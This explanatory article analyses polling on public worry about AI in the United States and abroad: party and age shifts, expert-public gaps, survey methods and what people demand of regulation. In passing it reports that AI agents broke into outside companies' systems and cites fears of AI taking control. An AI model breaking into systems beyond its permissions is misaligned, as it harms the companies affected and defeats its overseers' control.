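Philip Ball, the technology journalist Karl Bode and others argue that AI companies can benefit from public alarm. When a company warns that its product might end the world, it also advertises the product's power, which helps attract customers and investors. Frightened voters may also support rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify, and were creating fear of extinction to justify restricting it. David Sacks made a version of the same charge in September 2026 when he spoke of "regulatory capture".

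Critics can cite parts of the companies' record on regulation. About a month after Sam Altman suggested AI licensing to the Senate in 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to water down parts of the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's general support for regulation didn't extend to every proposed law. It also doesn't fit well with the theory that the company was plotting to shut out rivals, because a company that wanted expensive rules as a barrier should have welcomed a bill aimed at developers who could afford them.

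Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic. The argument about extinction is also decades older than the companies, and many of the people who make it, including Yudkowsky, want the companies shut down or stopped.

Fear seems to work badly as advertising to the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The warnings might still impress investors and business customers, who could reasonably conclude that a system its makers consider dangerous must also be able to do useful work. Polls of the general public don't measure this effect.

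A company can also profit from a warning that its leaders sincerely believe. If Amodei or Altman benefits from talk of catastrophe, that is a reason to check their claims against other evidence, but the size of the risk doesn't depend on their motives.

The public seems to grasp this distinction. In Politico's September poll, which Landymore reported, about half of the respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings. In the same month, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. If both polls describe the same public, the overlap must be at least

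74 + 50 − 100 = 24 per cent

So about a quarter of Americans, and probably more, distrust the executives but still think they mean what they say about the danger. These people may find the warnings more believable because they would expect executives to play the danger down. But worry could also lead people to believe the executives are sincere, since someone who already thinks AI might kill everyone has little reason to suspect that executives who say so are pretending.

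## Who worries most, and is AI becoming a party issue?

Pew's national figure for concern about AI was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026, but concern shifted between groups. In 2023, Republicans and people over 50 were the most worried. Concern has since fallen in both groups and risen among Democrats and adults under 30. Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on most questions, though majorities in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

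### Democrats overtook Republicans

The table gives the share of each party who told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Most of the figures up to 2025 come from Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, which counts independents with the party they lean towards. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the Republican lead in 2021 at about 15 points, and Roser gives the figures for 2026.

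| Pew survey | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | About 46% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| July–August 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

Since 2023, concern has risen ten points among Democrats and fallen ten among Republicans. The two changes cancel out, so the national figure looks steady. Nearly all of the Republican fall had happened by June 2025, while Democrats' concern rose about five points before that date and about five more after it.

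The seven-point gap between the parties in Pew's 2026 survey is unlikely to be chance, since its margin of error was a little under 4 points, assuming each party made up about 45 per cent of the 3,488 respondents. The rise in worry among Democrats since 2025 is also larger than its margin of error, about 3.5 points. Some of the change may come from people switching parties. A worried Republican who starts leaning Democratic lowers the Republican figure and raises the Democratic one without changing their mind about AI.

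In YouGov's series, liberals' concern about extinction from AI has risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023. Conservatives' concern has stayed at about 45 per cent, whereas Republicans' concern about AI in daily life fell.

Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about AI taking jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found a 14-point gap, according to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. In another poll, 41 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI taking their jobs, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*. CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent of liberals expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, compared with 56 per cent of conservatives.

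### How leaders divide the public

An elite cue can tell people which side of an issue their party is on. The political scientist John Zaller described the process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People hear arguments about an issue, mostly from politicians and the media. Those who follow politics notice who is making each argument and tend to reject the ones from the other side. People then answer pollsters' questions using whatever arguments they have kept. The public tends to move together when leaders in both parties agree, but when the leaders disagree, their supporters' opinions diverge, most of all among the people who follow politics most closely.

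Climate change is a well-studied example of an issue becoming partisan. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did, according to Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008).

Jon Krosnick and colleagues recorded an early stage of the partisan split over global warming in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (2000). They surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for an international agreement on emissions, which many Republicans opposed. National opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Pew's surveys on AI since 2023 show the same pattern.

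Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012) and found that concern followed politicians' statements and votes much more closely than it followed extreme weather or new scientific findings. This is a correlation, and politicians also follow their voters. Better evidence of cause comes from experiments that Leaf Van Boven and colleagues described in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018). When they randomly varied which party they said had backed a policy, both Democrats and Republicans preferred the policy attributed to their own party.

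People can also turn against a view because politicians from the other party express it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula concluded in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change largely in reaction to Democratic politicians. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, a Republican president who dismisses the danger could make Democrats more worried without reassuring many Republicans.

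### The split came before the "hoax" posts

President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in posts on 14 September 2026. Pew published its party figures two days later, but it had finished interviewing eleven weeks before the posts, so the figures cannot reflect a reaction to them.

Other polls also show that the gap already existed. In March, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. YouGov's September figures for liberals and conservatives were online by the 15th, so most or all of the interviews must have taken place before the posts.

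Republicans had cues on AI before these posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes the posts as an escalation of the administration's "long-standing opposition" to AI regulation, and Trump as a supporter of faster AI development from the start. But now he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which gave Republicans a much clearer cue about which side to take.

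The timing therefore fits an earlier version of the elite-cue explanation, in which Republicans relaxed as their party's leaders embraced AI. Polling on AI companies also fits it. Republicans and Democrats rated the companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris reputation survey, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, according to The Washington Times (2026), which links the change to the new administration. Opinions of the technology itself may have divided less. In the same survey, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

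Pew's figures for 2023 and 2025 don't show whether Republican concern fell before or after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Cues from his administration also can't explain why Democrats' concern rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president and concern was rising across the country.

A rival explanation is that people worry more about AI when they don't trust whoever runs the government to regulate it, even if no one has given them a cue about how dangerous it is. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Pew Research Center found. More Democrats (54 per cent) trusted the European Union to do so. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become the more sceptical party about the government's ability to regulate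 AI. Both explanations predict that Democrats would become more worried under Trump, so the national polls can't distinguish between them.

No one yet knows whether the September posts widened the gap. A few days after them, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. In October, ABC News reported that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. Both gaps are larger than the seven points Pew found in June, but the questions were different, and neither newer result can be compared with an earlier one by party.

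One poll suggests that the message hadn't reached many Republicans at first. *Trump and AI* reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, drawn from web panels, on 15 and 16 September. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI and 42 per cent were unsure. Asked about their own priority for AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent chose innovation. Among Democrats, 80 per cent chose safety, but with samples this small the seven-point difference could be chance.

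### Where the parties still agree

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more AI regulation, though the Democratic majority is larger. In summer 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77 and 53 per cent in late winter.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards in September. Suppose that everybody among the other 14 per cent was a Republican, and that Republicans made up 30 per cent of the sample. The share of Republicans in favour would then be

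(30 − 14) / 30 ≈ 53 per cent

so a majority of them very probably supported the standards, and the true figure must be higher unless no Democrat or independent disagreed.

Republicans have also moved against Trump's position on at least one issue. He champions the building of data centres, yet Republican opposition to new ones nearby rose from 39 to 54 per cent between Annenberg's two surveys, a larger rise than among Democrats (57 to 69 per cent). Living near a proposed site, or expecting a higher electricity bill, may influence Republicans' views more than Trump's position does.

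Republican leaders also give differing cues. Steve Bannon and Senator Ted Cruz have taken the warnings about advanced AI seriously. Senator Josh Hawley, a frequent critic of AI companies, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing a federal testing programme for advanced AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) noted bipartisan calls for regulation on the day of Trump's posts. On Zaller's account, a party whose leaders disagree should be slower to take a single position.

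The size of the party gap also depends on the risk. In ABC's October poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and eliminating many jobs. The gap in the share seeing a high risk was 13 points for losing the ability to make decisions without AI (68 per cent of Democrats against 55 per cent of Republicans) and 30 points for economic inequality (66 against 36). Annenberg found that 58 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. The parties disagreed about inequality and the environment long before ChatGPT, so people may be applying existing party loyalties to AI.

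Clearer Thinking is the main source that found no party division. In its survey, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. This is compatible with Pew's series, because a survey taken around the middle of 2025, when the two parties' levels of concern crossed, should have found no difference. Annenberg's summer survey found that 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than the small gap suggests. The margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so the true gap could be zero or larger than Pew's.

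### Young adults caught up

Young adults used to be much less worried than older adults. The table gives the shares who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

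The gap between the youngest and oldest adults shrank from 19 points in 2023 to four points by 2026. Pew's headline is about the change among young adults, but the fall among people aged 50 to 64 was nearly as large. These shifts partly cancel out in the national total, as the party shifts do.

Gallup found a steeper change. The share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. That share was 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

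Young adults are now the most worried about AI on some questions but not on others. In Pew's survey, the over-65s are about as concerned as the under-30s. In Annenberg's, 47 per cent of under-30s expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 per cent of over-65s. In ABC's, 65 per cent of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. Many older people seem to feel uneasy about AI without expecting it to do more harm than good.

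Most of the 13-point rise in worry among under-30s must come from young people who changed their minds. Some must come from new people entering the group, since a quarter of those aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were too young for Pew's 2023 survey. But for turnover alone to add 13 points, the share who are worried would have to be 52 points higher among the newcomers than among the people who had turned 30, which is hardly credible.

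Party accounts for little of it either. Suppose 60 per cent of young adults lean Democratic and 40 per cent Republican, and that each group's concern changed after 2023 as much as its party's did. The expected rise would be

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points

compared with the actual 13. Even if every young adult were a Democrat, it would be only 10.

Fear for jobs is a more promising explanation, because the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce jobs rose by 12 points in two years in Pew's surveys. But that rise only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64, and Gallup found that people aged 45 to 59 were more likely to expect job losses (84 per cent) than people under 30 (75 per cent). If job fears explain why the young have become more negative than everyone else, the same forecast must matter more to people who have yet to start a career.

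Unfamiliarity with AI can't explain why young people aren't more optimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, only 15 per cent of under-30s hadn't used AI in the past month, compared with 34 per cent of over-65s. Among heavy users of all ages, 29 per cent were negative about AI, compared with 54 per cent of non-users, so based on use alone, young people should be among the optimists.

Young people's answers suggest that several worries about AI have built up at once. In Annenberg's data, the largest gap between the youngest and oldest adults is on the environment, where 67 per cent of under-30s and 35 per cent of over-65s expected AI to do harm. That gap is far outside the margin of error of about 11 points, even with only 213 young respondents. The gap on jobs was 19 points. Pew found that young adults largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to come by, and that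 they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. None of these surveys tested which worry came first or how much each contributes to young people's overall concern.

### Sex, education and income

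Differences between men and women are small on most measures of worry. Clearer Thinking found that being a woman predicted slightly more concern, while in the CBS poll 65 per cent of both men and women expected AI to reduce jobs. Men and women differ more in how they use AI. In June 2025, 31 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women told YouGov that they had used AI to draft or proofread something. The figures for coding were 19 per cent and 7 per cent.

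The evidence on education is contradictory. Da Costa reports that college graduates were the most worried about losing jobs to AI, though half of them regularly used it. In the poll that AM 1460 The Answer described, less educated people worried more, and about 41 per cent of people in households earning under $50,000 were concerned about AI replacing them at work. Neither result is surprising, because graduates' fear of obsolescence had almost caught up with other workers' by 2023 in Gallup's yearly work survey, so different polls could easily put either group ahead. People on low incomes also have less to fall back on if they lose a job.

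### AI experts are more optimistic

The gap between AI experts and the public is larger than any gap between parties or age groups. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It defined experts as people living in the United States who had written for or presented at a recent AI conference and confirmed that their work or research involved AI. This included academics and company employees, but not economists or lawyers who had never taken part in such a conference.

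| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Government regulation won't go far enough | 56% | 58% |

Experts expected far more benefit from AI than the public did, but were just as likely to fear that regulation would be too weak. An optimist about AI can still want strict rules. A researcher can also expect AI to do good overall while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey.

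Experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to work on it and many earn their living from it, so their optimism isn't a neutral standard for judging the public. Most of them are men, and 63 per cent of male experts expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. Sex doesn't fully explain the gap between experts and the public, because even the female experts were about twice as likely as the public to expect a positive effect.

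Pew did not weight the experts' answers, which describe only the people who took part. They also date from almost two years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and some experts may have changed their minds since. YouGov's March 2026 survey is newer, but it covered people who had ever worked in the technology industry, few of whom would count as AI experts. Among those who gave an opinion, 46 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 48 per cent of the public.

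## Is the worry as strong outside the United States?

The worry is weaker in most other countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries answered Pew's question about concern and excitement in the first half of 2025. The table shows ten of those countries.

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
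|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| Median of all 25 | 34% | 42% | 16% | |

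Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks (47 per cent) were about as concerned as Americans, and Canadians (45 per cent) were nearly as concerned. In the other 19 countries, concern was at least 11 points below the American level, too large a gap to be explained by sampling error with roughly 1,200 people per country.

People who aren't mainly concerned about AI aren't necessarily excited about it. South Korea had the lowest figure because most Koreans chose the middle option, and it and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. India's 19 per cent is low partly because a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who did, about 26 per cent (19 / 74) were mainly concerned, still only half the American share.

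A more recent Pew survey of 37 countries found more awareness of AI and "growing concern in some places", according to Lippert (2026), *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that the expectation of job cuts was also especially widespread in those countries. The United States was the third most pessimistic of the 37, with 71 per cent expecting fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

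Five days after Pew published its findings, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries with a much more positive headline. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry was high in Western countries. The two headlines are compatible because Gallup's is about feelings and Pew's is about jobs.

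### Nervous and excited since 2023

The longest international series is Ipsos's survey, run every year since 2022. The latest covered 23,532 people in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people nervous and whether they make them excited, so people can say yes to both. On average, 50 per cent were nervous and 51 per cent were excited, and *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) notes that these are often the same people. In India, where 63 per cent were nervous and 79 per cent were excited, at least 42 per cent must have been both.

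Nervousness is higher than in 2022 in every country with a figure for both years, but almost all of the rise came in the first year, as ChatGPT spread. Pew's American series jumped at around the same time, so purely American events, such as the Senate hearings of 2023, are unlikely to have caused most of the American jump. The shared timing doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the extinction warnings, which also made news in many countries.

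Changes since then have differed between countries:

| Country | Nervous, 2023 | Nervous, 2026 | Excited, 2023 | Excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 64% | 36% | 33% |
| Canada | 63% | 67% | 37% | 26% |
| Great Britain | 65% | 62% | 42% | 29% |
| Germany | 46% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| Japan | 23% | 31% | 51% | 47% |

Ipsos gives a margin of 3.5 points for samples of this size, so a change of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. The British and the Canadians have become much less excited about AI, but not clearly more nervous. Nervousness rose more in Japan than in any other country in the series, though the Japanese remain among the least nervous. Ipsos publishes no earlier figures for India to compare.

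People in the countries most excited about AI are also the most likely to expect it to replace their jobs. In Thailand, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, as did 58 per cent in India and 52 per cent in China, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in the Netherlands. Excitement in Asia therefore can't be explained by a belief that one's own job is safe. Yet more than half of the Chinese and Indian respondents thought AI would improve the job market, perhaps because they expect to find better jobs or take "replace" to mean that their work will change.

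### Who answers online in a poorer country?

Ipsos interviews people online. It considers 17 of its national samples representative of adults under 75, and warns that the other 15, including those from China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, are more urban, more educated or better off than the general population.

To join an online panel, a person needs regular internet access, enough schooling to read questionnaires comfortably, and some contact with the companies that recruit panelists. A farm worker who shares a phone with relatives is unlikely to have all three. Weighting the responses can't correct for the absence of people who are offline.

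Indonesia shows how large the distortion can be. In the Ipsos survey, 89 per cent of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is. A year earlier, Pew had interviewed Indonesians in person and found that 43 per cent had heard nothing about AI. Only 54 per cent had heard even a little, so the national share with a good understanding could hardly have been higher.

If *c* is the share of the population that an online panel can reach, *a* the share of those people who are hopeful and *b* the hopeful share among everyone else, then the panel overstates hope by

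(1 − c) × (a − b)

Suppose an online panel can reach only 40 per cent of a country's people, and 70 per cent of those people are hopeful about AI, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. A survey using the panel would show 70 per cent of the country as hopeful, when the true figure was 55. It is fairly safe to assume that online panels overstate hope rather than understate it, because Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI.

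Twenty-two countries appear in both the Ipsos survey and Pew's 2025 survey. Pew interviewed people by telephone or face to face in nearly all of them. The table gives the median for the seven middle-income countries and for the 15 high-income ones.

| Answer | Middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 32% | 35% |
| Pew: more excited than concerned | 14% | 16% |
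| Ipsos: nervous | 48% | 49% |
| Ipsos: excited | 65% | 37% |

The finding that poorer countries are much more hopeful comes entirely from the last row. Including Pew's middle option doesn't produce a large gap either. Among people who answered, the median share who were at least as excited as concerned was 66 per cent in the middle-income countries and 64 per cent in the high-income ones. There may be a real gap, since Pew's larger 2026 survey found more concern in high-income countries, but the online samples exaggerate it.

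Besides sampling, the difference may come from *acquiescence*, some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which may be more common in some countries than in others. In India, 67 per cent agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 63 per cent agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work. At least 30 per cent must have agreed with both, although the statements contradict each other. The same is true of at least 31 per cent in China. In the United States the two figures are 49 and 23 per cent, so perhaps nobody agreed with both. Acquiescence would raise the figures for both excitement and nervousness in the Ipsos survey, but not in Pew's, which makes people choose between feelings. This may be why Indians appear almost as nervous as Americans in the Ipsos survey but far less concerned in Pew's.

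### Why do countries differ?

The most popular explanation for the differences between countries is income and growth. In a June poll by Public First, Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans, while Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most positive (GZERO Media, 2026). GZERO Media links the optimism to hopes of economic growth. In the Ipsos survey, 77 per cent of Chinese and 65 per cent of Indian respondents thought AI would improve their country's economy, compared with 24 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Canadians.

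These hopes are probably part of the answer, but they could as easily be a result of optimism about AI as its cause, since people who like AI tend to expect good things of it. Income also doesn't explain the extremes in Pew's figures. South Korea and Israel are rich and had two of the three lowest levels of concern, while Brazil, a middle-income country, had one of the highest. Optimism in Asia also predates today's chatbots. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* (2020) found that majorities in most of the Asian publics it surveyed called AI good for society.

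*Trust in government* predicts concern somewhat better. The share of people who told Pew they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India, and was low in the United States, at 44 per cent. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between trust and concern is about −0.5, on a scale where −1 would mean that concern fell in perfect step as trust rose and 0 would mean no relationship. Trust therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern (0.5² = 0.25). Australians are an exception, with high trust and high concern, and so are the Japanese, with low trust and low concern.

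The pattern also holds within countries. In Greece, 51 per cent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16 per cent of those mainly concerned. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, likewise found that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI itself. But neither finding shows whether distrust causes worry, which is also unclear in the United States.

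People in richer countries have heard much more about AI (the correlation with national income per head is 0.81). Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to be slightly more concerned, though that correlation is only about 0.36 and could be chance with 25 countries. Within many countries, however, people who have heard a lot are more excited than those who have heard less. Among South Koreans, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. So hearing about AI can't simply make people worried, and something else about well-informed countries probably makes them more anxious.

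Many people in poorer countries were also giving an opinion about something new to them. In Kenya, 49 per cent had heard nothing about AI, but only 10 per cent declined to say how its growing use made them feel. At least 39 per cent of Kenyans therefore based their answers on the interviewer's definition of AI, much the same harmless-sounding one that Pew had given Americans in 2021.

Translation may affect these comparisons more than pollsters usually admit. Pew asks about being "concerned" and Ipsos about being "nervous", and the results correlate at only about 0.4 across the 22 countries in both surveys. This suggests that the two words don't measure the same worry. Italy and Brazil are near the top of Pew's list but below average on Ipsos's. The Italian *nervoso* often means irritable, so if Ipsos used it, some worried Italians may not have agreed that it described them.

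The most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, India, Ireland and Great Britain, in that order. English is the main language in six of the seven, and "nervous" may be a milder word than its translations, and so easier to agree with. Another possible explanation is that these countries share news, and most of the best-known warnings about AI were written in English. A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking bilingual people the question in a randomly chosen language.

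Question wording can also change the results within a single region. In a European Commission Eurobarometer survey on robots and AI at work, published in February 2025, more than 60 per cent of people in the European Union viewed them positively, and 84 per cent wanted the technology managed carefully. People probably answer more favourably when asked about useful tools in the workplace than when asked how AI in daily life makes them feel.

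### Britain

The British are closer to Americans in their worry about AI than most Europeans are. Fewer of them told Pew that they were mainly concerned (39 per cent against 50), but they are about as nervous in the Ipsos survey and about as likely to expect AI to make the job market worse (56 per cent against 55).

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The polling company Opinium questioned four separate samples in April 2026: 2,000 members of the public aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees. King's intends to repeat the survey but so far has results from only one round.

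| Answer | Public | Young people | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will probably eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 56% | 57% | 63% | 59% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% | 10% |

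Employers are more optimistic about jobs than everybody else, though they worry about the economy nearly as much. Among employers, 49 per cent think AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17 per cent of the public. They may know more about their own hiring plans, or they may prefer not to see themselves as the people who will lay off workers. Still, 51 per cent of them predicted that companies would spend the savings from AI on more AI instead of on new staff.

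Students were the most likely to expect civil unrest, but 43 per cent called AI positive for humanity, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Much of the difference over unrest arises because 31 per cent of the public didn't know, compared with 10 per cent of students. Among those who chose an answer, 32 per cent of the public and 38 per cent of students expected unrest. Leaving out the "don't knows" also makes the public clearly more pessimistic than students about jobs, with 77 per cent of the public and 62 per cent of students expecting AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates.

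British workers, like American ones, worry less for themselves than for others. In the Ipsos survey, 22 per cent thought AI was likely to replace their own job within five years, down from 28 per cent in 2023, though a fall of that size could be due to chance.

It is much harder to say how many people in Britain fear extinction. In the King's survey, 41 per cent agreed that they were afraid of AI, but the statement didn't specify what they were afraid of. Biały and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed hardly ever asked about artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that most extinction warnings concern. Of those studies, 28 per cent covered the United States and 9 per cent the United Kingdom. The closest thing to an international result comes from Public First's poll. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was among the most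 common fears in that poll, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control".

These surveys also don't show whether the events of September 2026 changed opinion abroad. Ipsos and King's had finished interviewing by the end of April, and Public First's results were out in June. Pew and Gallup published theirs within two weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation, but a survey of 37 countries takes months, so nearly all of their interviews must have taken place earlier. The next King's survey will be one of the first chances to see whether British opinion has changed since September.

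## Does worry about AI change what people demand, vote for or do?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI development slowed and regulated. Very few treat AI as a main reason to choose a candidate, and fewer still protest. Data centres are the exception, as voters opposed them in November 2026 almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, though people mostly cite electricity and water as their reasons.

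### What people say they want

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News concluded from its own poll that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The 30 per cent wanted more than Dario Amodei, who had called for a slower pace rather than a halt.

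Support for stopping seems to depend on whether respondents can choose slowing down instead. In Bryson Gillette's poll for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. A year later, less than half that share chose much the same policy from a list in a Quinnipiac poll. The two polls used different samples and descriptions of AI, but people are unlikely to have become more relaxed during a year of break-ins and resignations. More probably, many people who would accept a pause prefer something milder when a pollster offers it.

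Safety standards are more popular than stopping or slowing AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards and 9 per cent opposed it. Since 77 per cent chose to stop or slow AI, at least 9 per cent of the public (86 + 23 − 100) supported the standards but chose neither option.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters in its June survey preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. The option of no regulation lost every comparison, and overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign on AI, found much the same.

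AP-NORC's September poll, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, also covered the government's priorities. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults thought keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that highly. President Trump's main argument against a slowdown is the race with China, which most Americans apparently consider less important than human control of AI.

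### When a limit has a cost

People can easily support safety when a pollster mentions no drawback. Three polls mentioned a drawback or offered a competing goal. In one, a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), voters chose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In another, reported in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the choice was between strict regulation and minimal regulation to promote innovation.

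| Poll | Safer option | Cost or competing goal | Chose the safer option | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Balara, 2025 | A careful approach | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | Strict regulation | Promoting innovation | 59% | 25% |

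More people chose the safer option each time. The lower figure in the last row may have more to do with the word "strict" than with innovation, because people can want careful development and independent standards without wanting strict rules. Only a split sample could isolate the effect of the trade-off.

The downsides in the table also fall on companies or on the country as a whole, so a respondent can accept slower AI development without giving up anything they use. Support may be weaker for measures that would change daily life, and The Argument's poll of registered voters offers a hint of this. Jain reports that in most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, even though many thought AI could cause mass unemployment. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

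### How much does AI matter to voters?

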